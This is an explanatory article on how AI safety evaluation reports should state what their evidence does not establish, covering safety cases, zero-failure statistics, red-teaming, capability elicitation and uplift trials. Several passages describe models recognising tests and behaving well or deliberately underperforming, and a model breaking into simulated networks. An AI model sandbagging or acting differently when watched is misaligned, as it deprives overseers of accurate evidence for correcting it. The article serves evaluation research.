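# Stating non-claims and evidential limits in AI safety evaluation reports

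## Evaluation reports, safety cases and what a non-claim is

A safety evaluation tests what an AI model can do, what it tends to do, or what people can make it do, to inform a judgement about risk. Companies that develop AI models publish the results when they release a model, as evidence that the release is safe enough. Each result supports some conclusions and leaves others open, and readers mostly have to work out which are which. Researchers disagree about whether developers should add a formal statement of what the evidence does not establish.

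### Evaluations, system cards and safety cases

Some evaluations examine only a model's output. A benchmark, for example, is a fixed set of questions or requests with a rule for scoring the answers. Other evaluations involve people. In red-teaming, testers try to get past a model's safeguards; in an uplift study, researchers compare how well people perform a task with and without the model. According to CSET's *AI Safety Evaluations*, an explainer from a policy research centre at Georgetown University, many of these tests measure stand-ins for a risk rather than the risk itself. To assess whether a model could help with a biological attack, for example, evaluators check whether it answers virology questions accurately or shortens the planning in a made-up scenario.

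According to *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026), Anthropic uses evaluation results to decide whether a model is ready to deploy, which safeguards to deploy with it and what safety research to do next. When the company calls a model safer than its predecessor, it means that the model scored better on a set of tests that someone designed. *When an Evaluation Becomes a Claim* (Samadi, 2026) describes OpenAI rules that require strong safeguards before release once a model crosses a "high" capability threshold, and during development too once it crosses a "critical" one. Inconclusive results can also affect these decisions. The second International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) records that several companies added safeguards to models they released in 2025 because testing could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons.

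Developers usually publish these results in a system card (some say model card or model report), a document released with a model that reports its safety tests and the conclusions the developer drew from them. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) notes that the company issues a system card with each release and a longer risk report every three to six months. Samadi lists the readers as researchers, regulators, journalists, business customers, civil-society groups, internal safety committees and future auditors, and observes that they interpret the same number differently. An engineer takes it as a signal about the model's behaviour, a governance team as grounds for a threshold decision, and an outsider as a public statement about risk.

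Government institutes and private firms, as well as developers, test models and write evaluation reports. Huo (2026), in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, reported for the American broadcaster NPR that Anthropic and OpenAI were expanding their work with outside evaluators, amid doubts about the state of the science and the evaluators' independence. The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) regards an independent evaluation as a snapshot and considers the science too young for evaluators to certify that a system is safe.

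A safety case goes further than a system card. It is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Engineers in aviation, rail and nuclear power wrote safety cases long before AI developers did. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) divides a safety case into a claim (for example, that the model cannot perform some harmful task), the evidence (such as test results) and the argument (the reasoning that connects the evidence to the claim). Developers write the case, regulators check it before approving a system, and auditors use it to hold the developer to account across later versions. Lee and colleagues also explain why the method does not transfer easily to AI. An aircraft control system follows a specification and does not change once certified, whereas AI developers train a model and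 then discover what it can do, and they may later update it without the knowledge of the businesses that built on it.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) comes close to a safety case. Its chapter on misalignment, the danger that a model acts on aims its developers did not intend, makes eight numbered claims, including that expected harm from known misalignment is low. A section on limitations follows, then one on considerations outside the chapter's scope.

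### What evaluators measure and what they claim

In *What Did We Actually Measure?*, Steph Batalis (2026), a biochemist who writes on AI and biology, explains how a sound result can lead to an unsound conclusion. Batalis starts from the journal clubs of graduate school, where students examined papers by asking what had been measured and which claims the measurement supported. Suppose a paper reports that a treatment suppresses production of a protein, based on a Western blot, a laboratory technique that shows how much of a given protein a sample contains. The treated cells contain less of the protein, but they may be breaking it down faster rather than making less, so the blot alone doesn't establish that the treatment suppresses production.

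Batalis treats AI evaluations as experiments of the same kind. Most people could pick the capital of Laos from a list of London, Paris, Rome and Vientiane, but fewer could name it unprompted. A high score on a multiple-choice benchmark is therefore weaker evidence that a model can produce the right answer than that it can recognise it. Likewise, a model that spots errors testers planted in published laboratory protocols may or may not be able to help someone whose experiment has just failed. Batalis is criticising the claims people go on to make about the results, not the evaluations themselves, which can be well designed and informative within their conditions.

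One invented result shows how far they can go. An evaluator sends a model 520 requests for harmful help, collects one answer to each, and finds nothing harmful. (The number is realistic: AdvBench, a public benchmark, has 520 prompts, and Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, builds a worked example on it.) A reader might conclude any of the following, from weakest to strongest:

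1. None of the answers collected on these 520 prompts was harmful by the evaluator's scoring rule.
2. The model would never answer these prompts harmfully, however often someone sent them.
3. The model seldom gives harmful answers to requests of this general kind.
4. The released product seldom gives harmful answers to its actual users.
5. Nobody can get harmful answers out of the model, even with skill and patience.
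6. The model is safe.

The evaluator observed only what the model's answers contained. Even a claim about how the model would answer the same prompts again goes beyond that, because its answers vary from one attempt to the next. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) sampled 10,000 answers to each of 313 harmful queries. The number of queries with at least one harmful answer was 6 to 60 times higher than with a single answer per query.

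A clean result is evidence about requests of the same general kind, provided the 520 prompts are a fair sample and the failure is not too rare. The strength of that evidence can be calculated. A conclusion about actual users also requires evidence that the test prompts resemble what those users send, and some assurance that the model has not simply learned to pass this kind of test. The result provides no evidence about a skilled attacker, since the evaluator did not act as one. "Safe" also covers dangers that no prompt tested, such as what the model might do when it runs software on someone's behalf.

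*What Do We Actually Mean by AI Safety?* traces much of the confusion in the field to people observing that a failure did not occur in testing and then claiming that it cannot occur. Professionals make similar mistakes too. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) reports that outside reviewers of a Google DeepMind safety case found that the claim at the top of its diagram was much broader than the one in the text.

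Overclaiming means stating or implying more than the evidence supports. A reader who dismisses the 520 clean answers as worthless makes the opposite mistake, underclaiming. Kaur argues that benchmarks are informative about a particular set of propositions, and that the field lacks the habit of stating which ones.

### Non-claims, and what they are not

A non-claim is a statement in a report that the evidence does not support a specific conclusion readers might draw. For the invented test, one example would be "This result does not show that the model resists users who rephrase a refused request." A note that the test does not prove the model is conscious would be true but useless, because readers are unlikely to draw that conclusion.

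Most reports also contain several kinds of statement that are similar to non-claims, and one report has examples of nearly all of them. US AISI and UK AISI (2024), the American and British government institutes, jointly tested OpenAI's o1 model before its release. Their report includes a non-claim that readers should not take the results as an indication of whether any system is "safe or appropriate for release". It also describes a limitation, which is a weakness of the study. The early version of o1 had trouble calling software tools, and the testers had to work around the fault. The report shows uncertainty, a range around a number, with error bars one standard error either side of each average score. Finally, it includes a legal disclaimer, which protects the publisher, that naming a commercial product does not mean that either government endorses it.

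An assumption, by contrast, is something that must be true for the conclusion to hold and that the authors take as given, such as that a developer's safeguards are switched on. This assumption can be false. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that filters meant to stop Claude models from helping with biological weapons did not run on some contractors' traffic for eleven months, until April 2026.

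The o1 report puts its non-claim about safety under the heading "Disclaimer", in the same short passage as the sentences about endorsement, where a hurried reader could easily mistake it for legal boilerplate. A non-claim doesn't need its own heading. UK AISI tested the hacking skills of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview on simulated computer networks that had no active defenders. It explained this limitation and, rather than leaving readers to infer the consequence, stated the non-claim that it "cannot say for sure" whether the model could attack well-defended systems.

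### Six kinds of evidential limit

Every good non-claim is based on an evidential limit, a feature of the test that restricts what its result can show. These limits fall into six kinds, though the boundaries between them are not sharp.

The most obvious evidential limit is sample size, meaning the number of prompts, attempts or participants in the test. The next is elicitation, the effort testers make to draw out a model's strongest performance. A success proves that the model can do the task, but a failure may only mean that the testers did not try hard enough. For this reason, *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) treats evaluations as a way to set lower bounds on capability. The institutes that tested o1 spent far less on each task than a human expert would have cost, and warned that their scores might understate what the model could achieve.

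Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the property it is said to measure. The examples of the capital of Laos and the undefended networks both concern construct validity. Bean, Hafner and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what matters*, reviewed 445 benchmarks from leading AI conferences and judged very few of them rigorous. Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. A model that recognises a test may hold back its abilities, which undermines elicitation. It may also behave well because it has noticed the test, which undermines construct validity, since testers then measure its conduct under observation. Bengio and colleagues report that models now distinguish test settings from real use more often than before.

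The configuration tested is the exact combination of model version, safeguards and harness that produced the result. The harness is the software that supplies the model's prompts, tools, memory, retries and control logic. Small changes to the configuration can affect results a great deal. The Decoder reported that in April 2026 Mythos Preview took over a simulated company network in 3 of 10 attempts. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reports that a month later a newer version of the same model succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts and also broke into a second network that no model had beaten before.

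A report also covers only certain risks. The o1 test dealt with biology, hacking, and software and AI development. Anthropic's August 2026 risk report is 186 pages long and analyses three threats. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* notes that these are not an exhaustive list.

Finally, a result holds only for a limited time. Some reports date their evidence. Anthropic's *2025 pilot risk report* (2025), for example, mostly describes the situation up to 20 August 2025. Results go out of date because users find new ways to get more out of a model, and because some behaviour takes time to appear. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview a 24-hour review before wider use inside the company, but the most worrying behaviour appeared only afterwards, in monitored internal use, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control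 Risk*.

### The dispute over formal statements

Hardly anyone defends overclaiming. The disagreement is about the remedy, and there are roughly three camps.

*NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues, 2026) proposes rules for papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. The rules would cover claims that a model is safe enough or its risks adequately mitigated, but not bare scores. Authors would list every such claim and attach a formal scope statement giving the system tested, the test environment, the components in place and the remaining uncertainty. Authors who cannot show their evidence even to a confidential panel would have to "right-scale" the claim. It could stay in the paper as context, but could no longer serve as grounds for calling a model below a danger threshold.

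They reason that the claims with the most serious consequences are currently the hardest for anyone else to check. They also give an example for a hypothetical test of whether a model helps with weapons, which states that the evaluation was offline, safety systems were disabled, no agent software was used, scoring errors were not estimated, and evaluation awareness was not controlled for. Strictly speaking, these are limits rather than non-claims, because a reader must still work out which conclusions they rule out.

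A second camp asks for good ordinary reporting. *AI companies’ eval reports mostly don’t support their claims* says companies should publish their results, explain how they interpret them and say what would change their minds, all of which "should be easy". *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from the Canadian government department ISED, asks evaluators for enough information that others can understand the results and use them responsibly. OpenAI's *Trustworthy third party evaluations* lists the details that should accompany each type of claim, including known limitations. None of these proposals rejects non-claims. A separate statement of them can seem redundant, though, if a report gives the method, setup and interpretation, because a competent reader can then see the limits of the result. But many of the readers on Samadi's list are not specialists and may miss those limits.

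The third camp expects formal statements to become boilerplate. NeurIPS already has a compulsory checklist that asks whether a paper discusses its limitations. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) answers, "We explicitly discuss limitations in Section 7." *Finding and Reactivating Post-Trained LLMs' Hidden Safety Mechanisms* (2026) still includes the checklist template's instruction to delete the instructions. These examples show that compliance can take little effort, but two papers are weak evidence, and pointing to a limitations section is a fair answer if the section is good.

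A darker worry is that a developer could use the statement to protect itself, by putting an awkward fact on record where few will notice it and pointing to it later. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* found that the card disclosed several ways in which safety had got worse, but "quietly beneath a reassuring headline". In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the pseudonymous critic nostalgebraist discussed Anthropic's earlier system card for Claude 4 and asked whether the company would have observed the same things even if the model had been deceptive and misaligned. A sceptic could ask a similar question about a list of non-claims, since a developer who had wrongly concluded that a model was safe might write the same list.

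## What a clean test result can establish statistically

How much a clean result proves depends mostly on the size of the test and the rarity of the failure. In the invented test of 520 harmful requests, the model answered each request once and gave no harmful answers. If a model answers a fraction p of such requests harmfully, and each answer is an independent draw, the probability that all n answers are harmless is (1 − p)^n. A model that fails on average once in 1,000 requests would therefore have a 0.999^520, or 59%, chance of completing this test without a failure.

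### The bound for zero failures

The same expression gives an upper limit on the failure rate. One asks how large p could be before a clean result became surprising, and statisticians usually draw the line at a 5% chance. Setting (1 − p)^n equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For n = 520, the upper bound is 0.57%, or about 1 in 174. A quick approximation is 3/n (here 0.58%), because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3 and, for small p, the logarithm of 1 − p is about −p. James Hanley and Abby Lippman-Hand explained this "rule of three" to doctors in *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?* (1983). In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995), Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues urged surgeons to remember the rule, which they give for samples above 30, whenever someone reports a complication rate of zero.

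The 95% means that a model with a failure rate of 0.57% or worse would pass cleanly at most one time in twenty. It does not mean that this model has a 95% chance of being better than 0.57%, because that also depends on what one had reason to believe before the test. An evaluator who knows that a nearly identical earlier version failed on 3 requests in 1,000 should still take that into account after the new version passes 520, since a model with that failure rate would do so 21% of the time. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* argues that it is "better to be candid than conservative", meaning that the analyst should use all the prior information and report the whole range of plausible rates, since a deliberately cautious bound may backfire in later calculations. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* adds that combining such bounds compounds their pessimism.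 Suppose harm requires two independent safeguards to fail, and each has passed 520 trials. Multiplying the two bounds gives about 1 in 30,000, but this assumes both safeguards are as bad as their bounds allow, so the product is more cautious than its 95% label suggests.

For these reasons, developers should be careful with the bound, but they should still report it. As Kaur points out, reporting it places no burden on them. The bound also translates directly into the non-claim that zero failures in 520 prompts do not rule out a failure rate of 1 in 200.

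### How far a clean result should move a belief

Kaur also uses a likelihood ratio to calculate how much more confident a clean result should make a reader. The ratio is the chance of a clean result from a model with an unacceptable failure rate, divided by the chance of one from a model with an acceptable rate. Multiplying the prior odds that the model is unacceptable by this ratio gives the odds after the test. Kaur mostly sets the acceptable rate at half the unacceptable one, because 50% is the reduction that safety reports most often claim.

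If the two possible failure rates are 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 2,000, the likelihood ratio for 520 clean answers is (0.999/0.9995)^520, or 0.77. A reader who initially thought both rates equally likely should lower the probability of the worse one only from 50% to 44%. If the rates are 1 in 100 and 1 in 200, the ratio is 0.07 and the probability falls from 50% to 7%. The same 520 answers are therefore much stronger evidence against a common failure than against a rare one.

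The table shows how many independent prompts must all be answered harmlessly to support each strength of claim. The figures are Kaur's, and recalculating them with the formulas above gives the same numbers.

| Claim | Failure rate 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Odds of the worse rate fall by half | 138 | 1,386 | 13,862 | 138,629 |
| A model at this rate would pass cleanly less than 5% of the time | 299 | 2,995 | 29,956 | 299,572 |
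| Odds of the worse rate fall tenfold | 458 | 4,602 | 46,049 | 460,514 |
| Odds of the worse rate fall a hundredfold | 915 | 9,204 | 92,097 | 921,028 |

The largest of the eight public test suites that Kaur examined has 2,100 items, which is enough for every claim in the first column but only the weakest in the second. How strong the claim must be is a policy choice. A regulator who starts from even odds that the model is unsafe, and considers releasing an unsafe model a hundred times as bad as an unnecessary delay, needs the claim in the bottom row.

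Kaur then sets a practical limit of 100,000 independent prompts and calculates that even a test of that size could not halve the odds if the failure rate were below about 1 in 72,000. For rarer failures, Kaur concludes that the field should stop asking for larger benchmarks and rely on other kinds of evidence. Kaur does not claim that help with biological weapons, or any other specific danger, is that rare, because nobody has measured the rates well.

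The row about passing cleanly does not depend on comparing a rate with half that rate. The other rows do, and their required number of prompts grows as the two rates get closer. To halve the odds that a model fails 1 time in 1,000, an evaluator needs 1,386 prompts if the alternative is half that rate, 770 if it is a tenth, and 693 if it is zero. Choosing an alternative below half the rate therefore reduces the number by at most half, so the conclusion about rare failures still holds. If the alternative is only 10% lower than the original rate, the number rises to 6,925.

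The limit of 100,000 is more open to dispute. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* is based on more than three million answers to the same 313 requests. Because the requests were repeated, the answers do not count as three million independent trials, but they do show that volume alone is no longer the obstacle.

One of Kaur's results is less reassuring than it sounds. If the worse model fails 1 time in 100, a clean run of 520 provides 1.4 times as much evidence as a run with a single failure. But at that rate, the expected number of failures is about five for the worse model and two or three for the better one, so a single failure also favours the better model, only less strongly. A clean run outweighs a single failure that favours the worse model only in a narrow range of failure rates, roughly from 1 in 750 to 1 in 375.

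Showing that a new model is safer than the old one requires even larger samples. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the failure rate from 1% to 0.5%, an evaluator needs about 3,679 prompts for each model. With AdvBench's 520 prompts, the chance is 23%.

### Testing whether a capability is absent

In *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?*, a paper for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), Bukkapatnam and Karuturi treat the problem as a hypothesis test. The evaluator chooses a threshold success rate, runs n independent trials and counts how often the model manages the dangerous task. The evaluator then checks whether so few successes would be unlikely from a model at or above the threshold. With no successes, the test is equivalent to the zero-failure bound, but it also covers runs with some successes. At a threshold of 1% and the usual 5%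 error rate, an evaluator can conclude that the model's success rate is below the threshold after 299 trials with no success, 473 with one, or 628 with two.

A test can have enough trials to show that a model's true success rate is below a threshold and still fail most models whose rate is below it. With 299 trials and no successes allowed, a model with a true rate of 0.5%, well under the threshold, passes only 22% of the time. A model with a true rate of 0.1% passes 74% of the time. The test's power is the probability that such a model passes. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi applied their methods to published data and found that several widely cited reports of absent capabilities were underpowered for the thresholds that the accompanying policy claims imply.

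*Target-Oriented Statistical Compression* (2026) also offers a way to reduce the number of trials, based on the sequential probability ratio test that Abraham Wald developed in the 1940s. Instead of fixing the number of trials in advance, the evaluator keeps a running score and stops when it crosses an upper or lower limit. If p0 is the threshold rate and p1 is a lower rate that the evaluator would accept, each unsuccessful attempt at the dangerous task adds log((1 − p1)/(1 − p0)) to the score, and each success adds log(p1/p0), which is negative. With p0 at 1%, p1 at 0.1% and error rates of 5%, a model passes after 326 unsuccessful attempts in a row, and each success along the way adds about 254 trials to that total. A model with a true success rate of 0.1% needs roughly 400 trials on average, compared with 628 for a fixed test of similar reliability. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi put the saving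 at up to 40% when the capability is truly absent.

Evaluators usually test for several capabilities at once, and each test adds another chance of wrongly clearing one. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi derive corrections for this. The simplest, Bonferroni's, divides the permitted error by the number of tests, so with ten capabilities the number of trials needed for each rises from 299 to 528. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026), a set of recommendations for uplift studies, calls for lenient corrections because strict ones can hide real risks. That advice applies where a significant result is a warning, which a strict correction could suppress. It doesn't conflict with using a strict correction here, because a significant result here clears the model and the correction makes clearance harder.

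### What breaks the formula

All of these numbers assume independent trials, which most benchmarks do not provide. Benchmarks often contain reworded versions of a modest number of templates. A model that refuses one prompt in a family of variants will probably refuse the others, so ten variants carry less information than ten unrelated prompts. Survey statisticians correct for this with the design effect, 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of prompts in a family and ρ is the correlation between answers within it. The effective sample size is the number of prompts divided by the design effect. With families of 25 and a correlation of 0.1, the design effect is 3.4, the 520 prompts count as about 153, and the upper bound rises from 0.57% to 1.9%.

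Kaur regards that calculation as a first approximation and prefers a beta-binomial model, which gives each family its own failure rate. For the same example, this model gives a bound of about 1.2%, still twice the simple figure. Both methods require a value for ρ, which the evaluator can't estimate from a clean run because the results don't vary within or between families. The estimate has to come from another model or another run that had failures.

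The error can be far larger with skilled attackers. An expert who sends a hundred messages, adjusting each based on the previous reply, has made one attempt. Kaur therefore counts whole campaigns as trials, each with a fresh start and a different operator or random seed. If five such campaigns of a hundred messages each all fail, counting messages gives 500 trials and an upper bound of 0.6% on the success rate, while counting campaigns gives five trials and a bound of 45%.

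Expert red-teaming can still be good evidence if the attackers succeed much more often against a dangerous model than against an acceptable one. In Kaur's illustration, a team would break a dangerous model 90% of the time and an acceptable one 10% of the time, so a single failed campaign cuts the odds that the model is dangerous by a factor of nine. A benchmark used to distinguish a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 from one of 1 in 2,000 would need about 4,400 clean prompts to cut the odds as much. If the team would break the acceptable model 85% of the time, one failed campaign cuts the odds by only a third. To find out which case applies, evaluators need to try the same team on a model known to have the dangerous capability. Kaur notes that laboratories often build such models but almost never report the result of this test.

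Developers have documented models that recognise when they are being tested. If a model behaves perfectly whenever it recognises a test, and it recognises 90% of the prompts, only 52 of the 520 answers show how it behaves when it does not recognise one. The upper bound on its failure rate in that situation is then 5.6%. If it recognises every prompt, adding more such prompts will not help. Evaluators rarely know what proportion of prompts a model recognises, so they cannot simply correct for it. The problem also affects the comparison with a deliberately dangerous model, which may not hide its abilities the way the model under test does.

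Finally, the bound applies only to requests like those in the test. Kaur compared AdvBench and another benchmark, HarmBench, with 9,089 real requests to chatbots. By two measures of textual similarity, the benchmark prompts resembled one another more than three times as closely as they resembled the real requests. But the real requests came from ordinary use, and benchmarks of harmful requests are supposed to look different from that. Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks to compare the benchmarks with, so the finding undermines claims about typical users more than claims about attackers.

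Wu, Sima and Szpankowski (2026), in *Certifying Capabilities from Finite Tests*, give the general theory. A good score on one kind of request guarantees nothing about another unless something connects the two. If a model will be used in many unrelated environments, evaluators can do little better than test each one separately. If the environments overlap, one well-chosen mixture of test items can cover them all, and the amount of testing needed depends mainly on how much they overlap.

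A claim that a model always behaves correctly is even harder to establish by testing, because all the model's errors may fall on a small set of inputs that nobody tries. Wu and colleagues' proof implies that if 100 of about a billion possible inputs cause errors, an evaluator who sees only the outputs needs on the order of ten million queries to distinguish the model from a perfect one. The proof concerns abstract classes of model, and real systems may be more regular than the worst member of such a class, but the evaluator would have to show that regularity by some means other than further queries.

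### What evaluators would have to report

Kaur turns these requirements into a template with 22 entries, which evaluators would complete for each category of harm before using a clean result in a safety case. They would state what counts as one trial, how many trials there were and how many failed, how strongly the answers were correlated, the upper bound, the likelihood ratio and the strongest claim the design supports. The last of these can be a non-claim. If evaluators suspect that a failure is too rare for any feasible test, Kaur wants them to state that clean results cannot certify the category and to name the evidence they rely on instead.

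Kaur's claim that laboratories already hold everything the template requires seems too optimistic. As Kaur acknowledges elsewhere in the paper, it is hard to estimate how often a procedure would succeed against an acceptable model, and an evaluator cannot estimate the correlation from a clean run. But the basic entries, which are the exact counts, the unit of analysis and the bound, take little effort to report.

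Reports often omit the exact number of harmful cases, the exact number of trials, or how the trials depended on one another. In Kaur's preliminary review of nine reports on models in the GPT, Claude, Gemini and Llama families, only one result included both numbers, and no report described the dependence. The reports date from 2023 to 2025, so the review doesn't show what the newest system cards include.

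A report can give exact counts but omit the rate that matters most to users, which is the share of answers that are harmful. Anthropic's model card for Claude 2 reported 4 harmful cases among 328 prompts, which gives a 95% interval of 0.33% to 3.09% for the share of prompts that can produce a harmful answer. But the testers had drawn five answers to each prompt, or 1,640 answers, and the card did not report how many of those were harmful. The rate per answer could be anywhere from 0.24%, if one of the five answers was harmful for each of the four prompts, to 1.2%, if all five were.

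### Lower bounds and ceilings

This section has so far discussed how often a fixed way of asking produces a harmful result. A capability, by contrast, is the best the model could do for someone who knew how to ask. Barnett and Thiergart's 2024 paper, *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, was early in stating that tests can set a lower bound on a capability but not an upper bound, because testers have no principled way to tell when they have reached the model's best performance.

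One example is CyberSecEval 2, a benchmark on which GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited only 5% of a set of buffer overflows, a common kind of memory error in software. A project called Naptime then gave the same model a better harness, and it exploited 71% at the first attempt and 100% with repeated attempts. More trials with the old harness would have narrowed the interval around 5%. That interval would have been correct for the old harness but useless as an estimate of what the model could do.

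The statistical test for absence avoids this objection only because it supports a narrower claim, an upper bound on one model's success rate with one harness and one set of tasks. To treat that bound as a limit on how dangerous the model is, someone has to argue that no relevant person will get much better results. *Safety Cases* (2024) suggests a wide margin of safety, because later improvements in the surrounding software may make a model more dangerous than it was in the test. A model that comes nowhere near completing a dangerous task is easier to clear than one that narrowly fails. The paper gives GPT-2, a weak model by recent standards, as an example of a model unlikely to cause a catastrophe. It rates this kind of argument as weak for much more capable systems, which would probably have some of the dangerous abilities.

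For more capable models, Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* argues that the developer needs a ceiling only on what particular people will achieve in a particular setting. If a red team of 100 full-time contractors is larger and more skilled than all the lone terrorists who might use the model, the team's best result is a reasonable ceiling on what those terrorists will achieve. Elicitation techniques will improve, but a developer that keeps the model on its own secure servers can repeat the test as they do and respond if the results get worse. It can't do this once the model's weights are public, and no red team can match the whole research community.

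Barnett and Thiergart had already conceded something similar for human misuse, provided evaluators are better than attackers at drawing out dangerous abilities, though they thought current evaluations fell short. So the two sides disagree about misuse less over the logic than over whether red teams are good enough. The original objection is stronger for models acting on their own, because a model might use abilities that no human tester found or deliberately perform badly on the test.

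*Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities* (2024) treats test results as estimates of a lower bound and examines how to keep those estimates from falling behind. Its formal model supports dividing effort between tests for abilities close to those already seen and tests for much more severe ones. The paper also describes how competition between developers can keep good tests from being developed or stop people from acting on the results.

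### No significant difference is not equivalence

Uplift studies have a related problem, though they compare two groups of people instead of counting failures. Because a study is too small, or simply by chance, it can find no statistically significant improvement in the group with AI even when AI made a large difference. Readers may then wrongly conclude that AI made no difference.

The most important example is *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). The researchers recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, and gave them up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. They randomly assigned 77 participants to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous biology. The other 76 had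 the internet alone. Everyone worked without guidance on harmless tasks that together imitate making a virus from its genetic sequence, and the staff who assessed the samples did not know which group they came from. The main measure was completion of three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus.

Four people with AI completed all three (5.2%), as did five without it (6.6%). The difference is −1.4 percentage points, with a 95% interval from −9.9 to 6.9. The AI group's success rate was 0.79 times the other group's, with an interval from 0.24 to 2.62. These results are compatible with AI cutting a novice's chance of success to a quarter or multiplying it by more than two and a half. The summary's statement that the models "did not substantially increase novice completion" correctly describes the people in the trial, but the interval is too wide to support it as a conclusion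 about what the models can do for novices.

Hong and colleagues planned the trial on the assumption that 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group would finish, and a separate panel of forecasters expected 12% and 27%. Far fewer did, which reduced the trial's power to detect a difference between the groups. At the success rate seen in the internet group, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling.

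To show that AI makes no important difference, researchers must decide beforehand how large a difference would matter, then show that the true difference is smaller. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* recommends this for every non-significant uplift result, along with samples large enough to give a 95% chance of detecting the smallest effect of concern. The usual method is a pair of one-sided tests, which show equivalence if a 90% interval for the difference lies entirely within the chosen margins. The published counts give an interval of about −8.3 to 5.4 percentage points, so the trial would have shown equivalence within a margin of ten points but not five. Choosing the margin now, after seeing the data, would prove little. Ten points would also be a strange choice because only 6.6% succeed without AI, so even more than a doubling of the success rate would count as unimportant.

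Other results from the same trial suggest that AI helped somewhat. In cell culture, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded against 55.3% of the others, a difference just short of statistical significance. Among participants who attended nearly every session, the difference was significant (79.7% against 62.5%). The researchers also tracked 22 intermediate steps, and a higher share of the AI group reached the step in 21 of them. Pooling all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimate that AI makes success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely (range 0.74 to 2.62), with about an 86% probability that the effect is positive. They chose this pooled analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it carries less weight than the planned comparison.

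Even a precise null result would have left several questions open. Participants did not have to obtain materials, set up a laboratory or carry out the steps as one continuous project, and the DNA work was simpler than it would be in practice. They had four hours of training in using AI, and 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image for a model to examine. More practised users might do better. The models date from mid-2025, and GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 arrived only in the last weeks. Hong and colleagues warn against using the results to estimate the worst that frontier models could do, or what novices could achieve with additional tools built around the models.

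## How measurement science states uncertainty

The bounds in the previous section account only for sampling error, which arises by chance from which prompts, answers or participants are in the sample. Metrologists, who study measurement, also have to allow for instruments that read high, rooms that are too warm and definitions that are too loose. Their standard method comes from JCGM's *Evaluation of measurement data* (2008), usually known by its subtitle, the Guide to the Expression of Uncertainty in Measurement, or GUM. JCGM is a joint committee of international bodies for weights and measures, standards, chemistry and physics. The GUM dates from 1993 and grew out of a survey of national measurement laboratories in the late 1970s. Almost all of the 21 laboratories that replied wanted a common procedure, but they did not agree on one. Under the GUM, a measurement result is complete only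 when it comes with a statement of its uncertainty.

### The method step by step

The person measuring first specifies the measurand, the exact quantity to be measured. A more accurate result requires a more detailed specification. Someone measuring the length of a one-metre steel bar to the nearest millimetre only needs to say which bar. For a result to the nearest micrometre, they must also specify the temperature and air pressure, and perhaps how the bar rests on its supports. Temperature matters because a metre of steel grows by roughly 12 micrometres for each degree Celsius of warming.

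If the specification gives the temperature only as "room temperature", and rooms vary from 18 to 25 degrees, the bar has a range of lengths about 80 micrometres wide rather than a single length to the nearest micrometre. The term for this in the official vocabulary of metrology, also from JCGM, is definitional uncertainty, which results from "the finite amount of detail in the definition of a measurand". It is the practical minimum uncertainty for any measurement of that quantity, so a better instrument will not reduce it. A more detailed definition will reduce it, but will also change what one is measuring.

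The next step is to write down how the result depends on everything that could noticeably affect it. The GUM lists ten common sources of uncertainty, including an incomplete definition of the quantity being measured, an unrepresentative sample, poorly known environmental conditions, personal bias in reading instruments, approximations in the method, and variation between repeated readings.

One then estimates the size of each source as a standard deviation. A Type A evaluation uses statistics on repeated readings, while a Type B evaluation uses any other knowledge, such as a calibration certificate, a manufacturer's specification or experience with the material. In one of the GUM's examples, repeated readings of a voltage average 0.928571 volts, with a Type A uncertainty of 12 microvolts. The voltmeter may also be wrong by a constant amount, which repeated readings would not reveal. The manufacturer's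 specification limits that error to 15 microvolts either way. With no reason to prefer any value between those limits, one treats them all as equally likely, which gives a Type B uncertainty of 15/√3, or 8.7 microvolts.

Independent sources combine as the square root of the sum of their squares:

u = √(c₁²u₁² + c₂²u₂² + …)

Each u on the right is the uncertainty of one input, and each c is how much the result changes when that input changes by one unit. The formula needs extra terms when inputs are correlated. In the voltmeter example, both c's equal 1, so the combined uncertainty is √(12² + 8.7²), or about 15 microvolts.

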